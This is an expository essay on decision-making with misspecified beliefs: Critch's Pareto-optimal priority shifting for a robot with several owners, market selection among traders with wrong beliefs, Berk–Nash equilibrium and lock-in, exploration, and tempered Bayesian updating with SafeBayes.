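Suppose a robot shifts priority between its owners more slowly than Bayes' rule, or not at all. Then Alice and Bob may both expect to gain from a trade in which Alice gives up some priority after an observation that Bob thinks more likely than she does, in return for more priority after one that she thinks more likely than he does. As Critch puts it, the policy is not Pareto-optimal as long as the robot could still settle a bet that both owners want to make.

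The loss from fixed weights depends on the actions available. If Alice and Bob were each 60% confident instead of 90%, the bet would be worth only 18 to each, and the robot should split the cake. Fixed equal weights lead to the same decision, so neither owner loses anything. Both prefer the bet only when each is more than two thirds sure.

Tempering, which raises each probability to a power below one before updating, can also change the decision. With the original beliefs and equal starting weights, a red cake makes the odds in Alice's favour 9 to 1 without tempering. With a power of one half, the odds are 3 to 1, and Alice still gets the whole cake. Below a power of about 0.315, the odds are under 2 to 1, and the robot splits the cake. By their own beliefs, each owner then expects 20 instead of 27, so neither would agree in advance to this much tempering.

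Critch cares about this loss because the owners can walk away. Suppose Alice and Bob could each buy a separate robot and would expect 23 from it. They would accept a shared robot that makes the bet, but not one that always splits. Critch thinks the difference could matter a great deal for two countries deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together or race each other.

### When both owners are wrong

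Critch and his co-authors evaluate policies by what the owners expect. The calculations that follow add the true chance of a red cake to their example, because what the owners actually get depends on it.

If the cake is red half the time, the bet gives Alice and Bob 15 each on average, while splitting the cake would have given them 20 each. Each expected to gain 7 over splitting but instead loses 5 on average. The bet is worse than splitting for both owners whenever the true chance of red is between one third and two thirds.

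Outside that range one owner gains, but the bet is still wasteful. Suppose Alice is right that the cake is red 90% of the time. The bet then gives her 27 on average and Bob 3. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake 70% of the time and split it otherwise. Alice would still get 27, and Bob would get 6.

| True chance of red | Bet: Alice | Bet: Bob | Ignoring the colour: Alice | Ignoring the colour: Bob |
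|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 70% | 21 | 9 | 21 | 18 |
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 27 | 6 |

Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) proved a general version of this result for an economy of traders in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*. If two people who both consume something disagree about the probability of any course of events, an allocation that is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs is not Pareto-optimal under the true probabilities, whatever those are. Economists object more broadly to agreements that rest on conflicting errors, but the waste in the table appears even when one owner makes no error.

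Splitting is not always the safer choice. Blume and colleagues describe two traders with logarithmic utility, one who thinks a state has a 60% probability and one who thinks it has a 40% probability. After trading, each gets 60% of the goods if the state they think more likely occurs and 40% if it doesn't. An even split is better for both only if the state's true probability is between about 45% and 55%. This range is narrower than in the cake example because these traders disagree less and bet less.

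With many observations, the bets accumulate. Suppose the robot divides a cake every day, and Alice and Bob have the same beliefs as the two coin forecasters. Alice gives red a probability of 40%, Bob gives it 65%, and the true probability is 50%. They start with equal weights, and the robot splits the cake as long as neither has more than two thirds of the weight. That usually ends once the observations favoring one of them outnumber those favoring the other by two or three. On day 200, the robot gives the whole cake to Alice in 74% of runs, gives it to Bob in 22%, and splits it in 4%.

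By Berk's theorem, Alice eventually gets all the weight because her model is less wrong. From then on she gets a cake nearly every day and Bob gets none. Splitting would have given them a combined 40 a day instead of 30. Yet both owners were glad to sign up, because each believed the other's weight would dwindle and expected close to 30 a day in the long run.

The winner, Alice, also keeps her errors, because the robot always uses her own beliefs to judge what is good for her. If the 45-cent ticket from the coin example paid out on a red cake, the robot would refuse to buy it for her from the first day, although a system that pooled the two forecasts would have bought it at the start. Under Critch's rule, Bob's forecasts never help the robot serve Alice, however good they are. Critch lists the exchange of information between owners as an open problem and suggests that Alice might give up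 some weight in return for what Bob knows.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in FrozenLake, a small computer environment in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid to reach a goal. In one version, every move works. In the other, the ice is slippery, and each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose.

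Desai and colleagues gave the agent two principals. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that moves never fail. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes in the slippery version. The agent always sees its location, so it only has to learn which principal describes the ice correctly. The researchers computed a policy with a standard approximate method and then ran it in each version.

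Where moves never fail, the agent first heads for goal 2, in the top right corner. Each successful move is more likely under principal 1's model. After eight of them, the record has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, under principal 2's model, so the odds have moved towards principal 1 by a factor of about six. At frame 9 the agent heads for goal 1 instead. On the slippery ice, the agent's first move fails. This is impossible under principal 1's model, so principal 1's weight drops to zero, and the agent goes to goal 2.

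Desai and colleagues also asked how the losing principal would judge the agent along the way. From each position they simulated 100 continuations in the world that the loser believes in. Principal 2's expected reward stays high until frame 9 and then falls sharply, while principal 1's collapses at the first slip. A principal who no longer expects anything from the robot has a reason to stop cooperating, but the theorem covers only the moment of agreement and assumes that nobody can leave later.

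In both runs one of the principals was exactly right, so the experiment did not cover the case where everyone is wrong. If moves instead failed 1% of the time, both principals would be wrong. Principal 1, who says 0%, would be off by one percentage point, and principal 2, who says 20%, would be off by nineteen.

The chance of eight successes in a row is 92%, so the agent usually turns towards goal 1 at frame 9 as before. But the first failure permanently reduces principal 1's weight to zero. The chance of at least one failure is about 50% after 69 moves, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A robot in long use would almost certainly end up serving only principal 2 and planning every route as if one move in five failed.

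A tiny change in what principal 1 reports reverses this. If principal 1 had given each move a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, each failure would cut principal 1's odds by a factor of 200, and about 24 successful moves would restore them. Failures come only once in 100 moves on average, so principal 1 would end up with nearly all the weight. Even a chance of one in ten billion would eventually produce the same result. Someone who says that moves never fail could easily mean any of these numbers.

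### Fairness and honest reports

In the published NIPS reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), one anonymous reviewer called the paper "conceptually genius" but doubted two of its assumptions. The reviewer argued that people may not insist on Pareto-optimality, because they often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that is tilted against them. They may also be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work. Another reviewer added that precise probabilities are often unavailable in practice and pointed to methods of planning with imprecise ones.

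Critch largely accepts the point about fairness. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he said that he does not take the result as a recommendation and considers it partly a negative result. He described a trade-off between fairness and cooperation. A policy that favours people whose beliefs predict better attracts more people who disagree to the project, but it then penalises those who were mistaken when they joined. The worst outcome he could foresee was that someone runs the formula as it is, and people join a system that looks excellent by their own beliefs but leaves some of them with almost nothing. He thought fairness should be an added constraint, but did not know how to balance it against cooperation.

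One possible constraint is a minimum share for each owner, with the robot settling bets only above it. Both Alice and Bob would expect to give something up, as with tempering. In the daily cake example, a rule that never gives anyone less than half would raise the owners' combined utility from 30 a day to 40, though in the long run Alice would get less than under the bets. The rule would also remove the attraction for owners who are confident that they will win.

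Critch would also like the owners to share information first, so that they begin on more equal terms. If Alice and Bob talked until both thought red had a 50% chance, neither would want the bet. Filan asked whether lasting disagreement between reasonable people makes sense, since a theorem by Robert Aumann rules it out for people who began with the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's current beliefs. Critch replied that people do not begin with the same priors. He also doubted that they ever fully know what they disagree about, because longer conversation usually reveals a confusion or missing information. That doubt is a problem for his own theorem, which assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them.

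Under this rule, an owner can gain by submitting a model they do not believe. A third reviewer thought the rule had the advantage of removing any reason to do this, because accurate models earn priority. In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob reports honestly, and Alice reports a 50% chance of red instead of her true 90%. If the cake is red, the odds are 0.5 to 0.1 in her favour, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, the odds are only 0.9 to 0.5 in Bob's favour, too close for him to win the whole cake, so the robot splits it. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, and Bob expects 18.

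Lying helps Alice here because she needs only enough weight to win the cake when it is red, and she can move the excess to the case where she would otherwise lose. Honesty maximizes a person's expected log score, but Alice is trying to win the cake.

Honest forecasts are easier to get when the reward for them is separate from control of the system. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), language models each submit a forecast and a stake, and their payoff depends on how their score compares with a benchmark set by the others. Each participant does best by reporting its true belief and staking in proportion to how much it expects to beat the benchmark, or nothing if it expects to fall short. This holds even if participants disagree and don't know each other's beliefs. A shared robot could use such side payments to collect forecasts from its owners,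 but they would still have an interest in how the forecasts affect whom it serves.

Critch told Filan in late 2020 that individual researchers had shown interest but that there had been no wave of follow-up work. Economists had already been studying a closely related problem for decades.

### Traders with wrong beliefs

A financial market also shifts resources towards people who predict well. In a complete market, where traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome, competitive trading leads to an allocation that is Pareto-optimal by the traders' own beliefs, as in Critch's theorem, with wealth playing the role of priority.

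In a simple case from *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley 2006), each trader has logarithmic utility, saves the same fraction of their wealth every period, and divides the savings among the claims in proportion to the probabilities they assign to the outcomes. If one trader gave the actual outcome twice the probability that another did, the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's doubles. Wealth shares therefore follow Bayes' rule exactly, and the price of each claim is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

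The trader whose beliefs have the smallest KL divergence from the truth ends up with all the wealth. Prices become correct if that trader's beliefs are correct, and stay wrong otherwise. If the two coin forecasters were traders who started with equal wealth, the price of a claim that pays $1 on heads would follow their combined forecast, falling from 52.5 cents to 40.

The result does not depend on logarithmic utility. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, whether a person's consumption dwindles to nothing in the long run depends only on their beliefs and patience, not on how much they dislike risk. This can fail in incomplete markets, where some claims are not for sale. In *The Market Organism*, for example, they mention an overly optimistic trader who saves too much and comes to dominate.

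Patience and accuracy can substitute for each other. For fixed beliefs and independent outcomes, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the discount factor, the value the trader puts on consumption one period later relative to consumption now. Anyone whose index is below the highest one vanishes. The forecaster who says 65% has a KL divergence 0.027 higher than the one who says 40%. With a discount factor of 0.98 against 0.95, the worse forecaster would still take all the wealth, and the price would settle at 65 cents. Critch's formula implies the same for a shared robot. If Bob discounts the future less than Alice, his later utility carries more weight in the sum, and the robot may end up serving him even though he predicts worse.

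When several traders tie for the highest index, prices never settle. Wealth moves back and forth between the traders with the most extreme beliefs, each of whom sometimes consumes almost everything and sometimes almost nothing. A trader whose beliefs lie in the middle of the tied group does worse, and Blume and Easley show that this trader vanishes if there are more than three possible outcomes. Whichever way the data drift, one of the extreme traders is ahead, and with that many outcomes the drift rarely returns to the centre.

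Comparing a trader with each rival in turn is not enough to tell whether the trader will survive, as Massari (2017) shows in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*. Suppose a coin is fair, and two traders give heads a probability of one third and two thirds. A third trader copies the beliefs of whichever of them is richer, and says 50% when they are equally rich. On every toss, the copier's forecast is at least as accurate as either of the other two, and it is exactly right when they are equally rich, but the copier still loses everything.

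The copier loses wealth by switching too late. Suppose the coin alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. Before the first toss, the two original traders are level, so the copier gives heads 50%. The trader who favours heads then moves ahead, and the copier adopts that trader's beliefs just before the coin lands tails. Over the two tosses, each original trader gave the outcomes a combined probability of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, while the copier gave them 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The copier's wealth relative to either trader therefore falls by a quarter every two tosses, and after 20 tosses it is less than 6% of what it was at the start.

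With random tosses, the copier loses the same quarter of their relative wealth each time the two leaders come level again. That happens about 24 times in 1,000 tosses on average, and 24 such losses would shrink the copier's relative wealth about a thousandfold. Yet no single rival beats the copier, who is repeatedly richer than whichever rival is behind at the time. Massari's condition compares each trader with all the traders at once. If all are equally patient, a trader vanishes exactly when their beliefs become hopelessly less accurate than the Bayesian mixture of all the traders' beliefs.

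A shared robot with three owners would treat them the same way. An owner who always adopted the model with the best record so far would seem reasonable, but would lose all priority if the other two owners' models kept trading the lead.

Massari also shows that a newcomer can reverse which of two other traders does better. One trader believes that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, and another, who is much more averse to risk, believes 70%. When only these two trade, the more accurate one ends up with nearly all the money. If a trader with correct beliefs joins them, both lose nearly everything, but the more accurate one loses it faster because the cautious trader bets less on mistaken beliefs.

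When all the available models are wrong, Bayes' rule may also be a poor way for an individual trader to learn. *Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025) compares two traders who start with the same set of models and see the same data. One updates by Bayes' rule, and the other moves only part of the way from the old weights to the Bayesian ones at each update. The slower trader never loses everything to the Bayesian, whatever the data. The Bayesian loses everything if some combination of the models predicts better than any one of them and the slower trader updates slowly enough.

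The coin forecasters meet this condition, since a mixture of 40% and 65% can equal 50%. A Bayesian trader who learns from these two models ends up saying 40% and loses about 0.02 in log wealth per toss relative to a trader who says 50%. Over 500 tosses, the ratio of their wealth grows more than 20,000-fold. A slow learner would gain somewhat less than the trader who says 50%, because their weights keep moving around the best mixture.

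This does not contradict Critch's theorem, which concerns the weights between owners and leaves each owner free to supply any model. An owner whose model blends several views and revises them slowly could gain priority at the expense of one who updates by Bayes' rule. But slow learning is not reliably an advantage. *Market selection and learning under model misspecification* (Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani, 2023) compared four ways of learning in two settings where every model was wrong, and found it difficult in general to rank them by long-run performance.

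## When the system's own actions decide which model fits

The coin landed heads half the time whatever the system forecast, but most systems that people might share also act, and their actions affect what they observe. If the duck managers allowed only light hunting every year, their surveys would show how the birds fare under light hunting, and models that disagree mainly about heavy hunting would get nearly the same scores. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) note that observations are typically no longer independent when the learner also chooses actions. The favoured model guides the action, which determines what data arrive and therefore which model is favoured next.

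A model of such a world has a separate KL divergence for each action, and its overall fit depends on how often the system takes each one. In the two small examples below, a system repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which succeeds or fails. Advisers A and B each predict each action's chance of success. The system gives the advisers equal weights at first, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the higher combined forecast.

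| Example | Action | True chance | A predicts | B predicts | Average change in A's log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 1 | 50% | 80% | 40% | −0.203 |
| Cycling | 2 | 50% | 40% | 80% | +0.203 |
| Lock-in | 1 | 50% | 60% | 20% | +0.203 |
| Lock-in | 2 | 65% | 10% | 60% | −0.881 |

### Advisers who lose credit when followed

In the cycling example, the system takes action 1 whenever A has more weight. A success then doubles A's odds and a failure cuts them to a third. Successes and failures are equally common, so A's log odds fall on average. Once B has more weight, the system switches to action 2, and B's log odds fall at the same average rate. Each adviser is too optimistic about the action they recommend and nearly right about the other one, so whichever adviser the system follows tends to lose weight. The weights never settle, because every trial moves the log odds by at least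 0.69 and the average change always favors the adviser with less weight.

Switching doesn't lower the success rate here, since the two actions are equally good, but the forecasts can still do harm. The system always predicts at least a 60% chance of success for the action it chooses, when the true chance is 50%. If there were a third action that both advisers correctly rated at 55%, the system would never take it, so on every trial its chance of success would be five percentage points lower than it could be.

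Economists have known of such cycles since 1991, when Nyarko's *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* described a monopolist who learns about demand with a wrong model. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) works through a version with two prices. The monopolist sells an average of 34 units at a price of 2, but only 2 units at a price of 10. The monopolist believes that average sales equal $\alpha-\beta\times\text{price}$, with $\alpha$ between 33 and 40 and $\beta$ between 3 and 3.5. The line through both points has $\alpha=42$ and $\beta=4$, which are both outside those ranges.

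If the monopolist charges 2 for a long time, the best-fitting line is $\alpha=40$, $\beta=3$. It predicts sales of 10 at the higher price, and revenue of 100 instead of 68. The monopolist raises the price and sells 2 units. If the price stays at 10, the lines that fit best predict sales of about 27 to 30 at the lower price, and the monopolist cuts it again. The price never settles, but in the long run the monopolist charges 10 in one period out of 36. The belief approaches $\alpha=40$, $\beta=10/3$, a line on which both prices seem to bring in 66.7, and small fluctuations keep changing which price looks better. There is no such intermediate position between the two advisers, so their weights keep swinging.

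### Advisers who gain credit when followed

In the lock-in example, the system takes action 1 as long as A has more than 44% of the weight. A's forecast for that action is off by 10 percentage points and B's by 30, so A gains weight. Below 44%, the system takes action 2, where A is off by 55 points and B by 5, so B gains weight. Whichever model leads early is therefore likely to stay ahead. If the system is locked into A, it never collects the data that would expose A's error about action 2, and its success rate is 50% per trial instead of 65%.

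Starting from equal weights, the system locks into A in about 40% of runs. This rises to about 70% if A starts with 80% of the weight, and falls to about 6% if A starts with 20%. The starting weights therefore affect which model wins, whereas with passive data and one best model they affected only how long the best one took to win.

The same thing can happen to someone who considers every possible value of an unknown number, rather than a list of only two advisers. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) describes a seller who produces either one unit or two. A competitor sees this choice and then produces one or two units, choosing two with probability 2/3 if the seller produced one and 1/3 if the seller produced two. The seller wrongly believes that the competitor's choice does not depend on the seller's own, and tries to learn a single probability.

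A seller who keeps producing one unit learns 2/3, and then expects a profit of 1.83 from one unit and 1.67 from two, so the seller continues producing one. A seller who keeps producing two learns 1/3, expects 2.33 from two units and 2.17 from one, and continues producing two. Each seller's forecast is exactly right for the output that seller has chosen, but the first seller earns 0.5 less every period. Either outcome can occur from any starting belief that doesn't rule out any probability.

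### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, gave a general account of where such processes can come to rest. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of the time that the system takes action $a$, let $g(\cdot\mid a)$ be the true probabilities of what follows, and let $p_k(\cdot\mid a)$ be those that model $k$ gives. The fit of model $k$ is the weighted divergence

$$K_k(\sigma)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(g(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,p_k(\cdot\mid a)\bigr).$$

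The shares $\sigma$ form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a set of weights on the models that meets two conditions:

1. Every action with a positive share is optimal under those weights.
2. Only models with the smallest $K_k(\sigma)$ have positive weight.

The second condition requires only that each player's beliefs be the least wrong, given the player's actions, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires them to be correct. The definition applies to a single learner or to several interacting players.

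The lock-in example has an equilibrium at each action. It also has a third, in which the system takes action 1 about 81% of the time and the two advisers fit equally well. In the cycling example the only equilibrium is to take each action half the time.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that at least one equilibrium exists when the sets of actions and outcomes are finite and the models meet mild conditions. They also proved that if behaviour settles, it settles on an equilibrium. That proof adds small random changes to the payoffs, so that choices respond smoothly to beliefs. Neither result guarantees that behaviour will settle, or that a system can reach every equilibrium. The third equilibrium of the lock-in example is unstable. Taking action 1 slightly more often makes A fit better, which leads the system to take action 1 more often still.

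### When behaviour settles

A system can keep switching actions even as the share of trials in which it takes each action settles. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, showed that after enough trials, almost all the posterior weight lies on models that fit nearly as well as possible given the shares so far, even if those shares are still changing. Each new trial changes the shares only slightly, so a smooth path in continuous time approximates their movement. If all such paths approach one equilibrium at a uniform speed, the shares converge to it with probability one. The theorem assumes a finite set of actions and rules out models that give zero probability to something that can happen.

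In the cycling example, if the system has taken action 1 less than half the time, most of its data come from action 2, where A predicts better. A then has more weight, so the system takes action 1. The share of time spent on each action converges to one half, although the weights never settle. The monopolist's shares converge in the same way, so the long-run average revenue is predictable even though the next price is not. Esponda and colleagues also give examples in which even the shares don't converge.

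Fudenberg and colleagues study when the system settles permanently on one action. They assume finitely many actions and outcomes, models that allow exactly the outcomes that can occur, and a prior that gives non-negligible weight to the neighbourhood of every model. Under these conditions, the system can settle on an action only if that action is optimal whichever of the best-fitting predictions the system believes.

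In their example, a monopolist can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the monopolist considers only two ranges, 0 to 8 and 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy, while the two models predict 37.5% and 62.5%. The models are equally wrong, so their log odds wander like those of the forecasters who said 40% and 60%. A price of 5 is best under the higher range, but sooner or later a run of poor sales makes the lower range look nearly certain, and the monopolist cuts the price to 4. At that price 75% of customers buy, exactly as the higher range predicts, so the monopolist regains confidence in that range and goes back to 5. This lowers average revenue per customer from 3 to 2.5.

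The two actions in the lock-in example pass a stricter test, because each is the only optimal action under the model that best fits the results of that action. If several models fit equally well, the action must be the only optimal one for every belief over them. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that passing this test is equivalent to a strong form of stability. If the starting weights are concentrated enough on models that fit about as well as the best one, the system settles on the action with a probability as close to one as desired. Heidhues and colleagues proved convergence with a continuous range of actions for cases where a single number summarises the learner's beliefs.

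### Explanations that fit equally well

Sometimes several models predict the same results for the chosen action but different results for other actions. If the models are separate entries on a list, further data from the chosen action never change their relative weights, so any preference among them comes from the starting weights. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that the result is different within a single model whose parameters vary continuously.

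Jin's main example is a worker whose career has stalled. In her model, her ability $q$ and circumstances $c$ each lie between 0 and 1, and two results have averages $q(c-d)$ and $q(q-c)$, where $d$ is a fixed threshold. Both averages are actually zero. Her model can explain this if she has no ability ($q=0$), whatever her circumstances, or if her ability and circumstances both equal $d$. Berk's theorem implies that her belief will concentrate on these two explanations, but doesn't determine how it will divide between them.

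The answer depends on how many parameter values near each explanation fit almost as well. After $t$ observations, the plausible values are roughly those whose KL divergence is within $1/t$ of the smallest. They form a strip around the first explanation, with width shrinking like $1/\sqrt t$, and a disc around the second, with area shrinking like $1/t$. The odds in favour of the first therefore grow like $\sqrt t$, or tenfold between 100 and 10,000 observations, so the worker comes to blame herself even though the other explanation fits just as well.

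In general, the posterior weight near a best-fitting value shrinks roughly like $t^{-\lambda}$, and Jin calls $\lambda$ the local learning coefficient. This coefficient is 1/2 for the first explanation and 1 for the second. The main theorem is that, for any prior that is smooth and positive everywhere, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting values with the smallest coefficient. It also assumes that predictions vary smoothly with the parameters and that all the best-fitting values predict the same results for the action taken.

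An explanation has a smaller coefficient if it needs fewer exact coincidences, or if those coincidences can be slightly off without much loss of fit. The second advantage can outweigh the first. If the worker's model raised the differences $c-d$ and $q-c$ to the third power, small departures from the threshold would hardly affect the fit, and she would come to blame the coincidence instead.

Jin then lets the worker pay to move to a job that she believes is less demanding but is just as unpromising. After moving, she could explain her failure by a coincidence at the new job's threshold, which would make the old job look even worse. Moving is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But after seeing the data from the new job, she blames her ability instead, and under that explanation moving only costs her money. Jin proves that a learner can settle only on a singular equilibrium, an action that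 is optimal under some belief that gives weight only to the surviving explanations. Only staying meets this condition.

In some problems no action qualifies and behaviour cycles, even if the learner's model includes the truth. Suppose the alternative is a management job in which the worker thinks ability is a handicap. While she stays in her old job, she comes to believe that she has no ability, so management looks attractive. As a manager she learns the true values of $q$ and $c$ and returns to her old job, where she again comes to believe the simpler explanation, that she has no ability. If her model includes the truth, behaviour can cycle only for true values that together have zero prior probability.

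### Deliberate exploration

An obvious remedy for lock-in is to make the system try the other action now and then. Designers would have to impose this exploration, because even a far-sighted planner may not explore on its own. It uses its current models to calculate what an experiment is worth. Once A has nearly all the weight in the lock-in example, the system predicts that action 2 will succeed 10% of the time and calculates that it would learn almost nothing from trying it. The stability result of Fudenberg and colleagues holds however much the planner values the future.

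Exploration works well when the only obstacle is missing evidence. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a central bank that must decide whether to peg its currency to the dollar. The bank thinks the chance of a speculative attack on a pegged currency is either 10%, which is correct, or 90%. If it starts out believing the higher figure, it lets the currency float and never learns how often a peg is attacked, even though under the true probabilities pegging is worth 1.15 per period and floating 0.5. A trial period with a peg would soon show which figure is right. The bank would still be wrong about the economy, since it puts the normal chance of a boom at either one third or two thirds when it is one half, but pegging is the better policy in both cases.

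The advisers are harder to correct because each has a single weight covering its record on both actions. If the system takes action 2 on one trial in ten while A leads, A's log odds still rise by about 0.094 per trial on average. Exploration reliably breaks the lock-in only if it takes up more than about 19% of trials. Correction takes longer if exploration starts late. After 1,000 trials of action 1, A's expected log odds are about 200. Equalizing the advisers' weights would then take about 14,500 more trials if the system explored on 20% of them, or about 230 if it took action 2 every time.

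The seller's case is worse. If a seller who favours producing one unit tries two a fifth of the time, the estimated probability falls only from 2/3 to 0.6, and one unit still looks better. The seller would have to produce two units more than half the time before the estimate favoured doing so. The data would clearly show that the competitor responds to the seller's output, but the seller's model has no parameter for that response.

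One could also give each adviser a separate weight for each action. With enough exploration, Bayes' rule would then favour A's forecast for action 1 and B's for action 2. Both forecasts are 60%, so the system would have almost no basis for choosing between the actions, even though action 1 succeeds 50% of the time and action 2 succeeds 65% of the time. No weights on these two advisers can produce a forecast of 65% for action 2, because both their forecasts are lower. Esponda and Pouzo make the general point that a learner with a misspecified model can keep holding wrong beliefs that depend on its own actions, even if it never stops experimenting.

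In Nyarko's problem, exploration can reduce revenue more than the cycle it prevents. Suppose the monopolist commits to charging 10 in 5% of periods. The best-fitting line then always implies, correctly, that 2 is the better price, and the cycling stops. But average revenue is 65.6, compared with 66.7 under the cycle, because the monopolist charges 10 more often than it did under the cycle. If it ends the experiments to save money, the share of periods at a price of 10 falls back towards one in 36, and the cycle starts again.

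## Slowing the update: a regression that Bayes gets wrong and tempering repairs

Resampling and exploration change the data that go into the weights. Tempering leaves the data alone and makes each observation count for less. After observations $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the tempered weight of model $k$ is proportional to

$$w_k\,p_k(y_1,\dots,y_n)^{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A rate of one gives Bayes' rule, and a rate of zero leaves the starting weights unchanged. If a model has unknown parameters, the power applies to the probability of the data under each setting of the parameters, before any averaging over them.

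Much of the interest in tempering as a remedy for wrong models comes from a regression experiment in Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shortened journal version 2017).

### A regression with uneven noise

The task is to predict a number $Y$ from up to 50 input variables. Model $p$ uses the first $p$ of them:

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1X_1+\dots+\beta_pX_p+\text{noise}.$$

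Every model assumes normal noise with the same variance for all observations. Bayes' rule spreads weight over the number of inputs, the coefficients and the noise variance, and the starting weights favour models with few inputs.

Only the first four inputs actually affect $Y$, each with a coefficient of 0.1. For each observation, the computer tosses a fair coin. On tails, it draws the inputs from standard normal distributions and adds noise with a variance of 1/20 to $Y$. On heads, it sets all the inputs and $Y$ to zero. Only about half the observations therefore have noise, so every model is wrong.

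One of the models, with four inputs, the right coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, still predicts the correct average of $Y$ for any inputs. It also has the smallest KL divergence and the smallest squared error in the set, and the noiseless points lie exactly on its line.

The noiseless points made the standard posterior's predictions worse. Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs. When the noise had the same variance everywhere, the standard posterior found the four-input model and predicted well. With the noiseless points, it moved to models with more and more inputs as data came in. Until about 100 observations, its squared error was roughly three times the best achievable, and its estimates of its own errors were too low. In a related experiment with polynomial curves, the standard posterior performed very well when fitted to only the noisy points, so discarding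 the noiseless half of the data would have fixed the problem.

With enough data the posterior recovered. Raising the limit from 50 inputs to 100 greatly delayed the recovery, although it made almost no difference when the noise was constant. Known theorems imply eventual recovery for any finite limit. The graphs suggest that with no limit the posterior would never recover, but Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove this. Grünwald and Langford had proved in 2007 that a posterior can never recover in a more artificial classification problem.

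Most other standard starting weights and several non-Bayesian methods of choosing a model gave similar results. The effect was weaker when the easy points also had a little noise. Grünwald and van Ommen call their setup "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to learn whether real data cause the same trouble.

### Hypercompression

The failure is puzzling because the Bayesian forecasts had a large squared error despite a good log score, the measure Bayes' rule uses to weight models. For any single model in the set, a log score close to the best implies a squared error close to the best. A general result, which holds even for wrong models, limits how far the total log score of the Bayesian forecasts can fall short of the best single model's. In this experiment, the expected shortfall after $n$ observations is at most about $3\log n$ plus a constant.

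They could have both because a weighted mixture of models can behave unlike any model in it. When all the inputs are zero, the coefficients make no difference, so the models agree and the combined forecast is narrow. At other inputs, the models' different coefficients lead to different predictions, which widens the combined forecast. The mixture can therefore imitate uneven noise, which no single model in the set can do.

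Some invented numbers show how much this can raise the log score. Suppose the combined forecast has a variance of 1/400 at the noiseless points, where its log score is 1.15 higher than the best single model's. If its squared error at the noisy points is three times the best model's, and its variance there is large enough to match, it loses only 0.40 in log score at those points. On average it gains 0.38 per observation, despite its much worse predictions of $Y$. A single model with a noise variance of 1/400 would score at least 3 points per observation below the best model, because its variance would be just as small at the noisy points.

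In one run that Grünwald and van Ommen plotted, the mixture's total log score exceeded the best single model's by more than 30 after about 90 observations. If the models and starting weights had been right, the chance of such a lead would have been below $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion. They call this hypercompression, because a forecast with a better log score can be turned into a code that stores the data in fewer bits. They conclude that someone who needs only a good log score can keep using Bayes' rule. The harm comes when people use the posterior for something else, such as predicting the average of $Y$ or finding out which inputs matter.

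The right fixed mixture of the two coin forecasters also beats both of them, but Bayes' rule does not keep the weights there. It gives a whole series of tosses an average of A's and B's probabilities for that series, so its total log score cannot exceed the better forecaster's on those tosses. A is the better one in the long run, and there is no other forecaster to take B's place.

After 60 observations, about 30 of them noisy, a model with 50 inputs has infinitely many settings of its coefficients that fit the noise almost perfectly. Most of these predict new observations badly and soon lose weight, but other settings that fit the longer record just as well take their place. Each bad setting eventually loses its weight, as Berk's theorem would suggest, but the bad settings as a group keep most of the total. In the plotted run, they kept it until about 100 observations, when there were roughly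 as many noisy points as coefficients. If the number of inputs has no limit, new bad settings may keep replacing the old ones forever.

### How SafeBayes picks the rate

A lower learning rate gives the data less power to pull the coefficients away from their starting values near zero. With a fixed number of inputs, a rate of 0.4 has the same effect on the estimated coefficients as a penalty on large coefficients that is 2.5 times as strong. The right rate depends on the true process, however, which nobody knows. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm estimates it from the data:

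1. List some candidate rates. The main experiment used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier observations.
3. Work out the log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) of each setting of the parameters on the next observation, and average these losses using the tempered weights.
4. Add up the averages and choose the rate with the smallest total, or the largest such rate if there is a tie.

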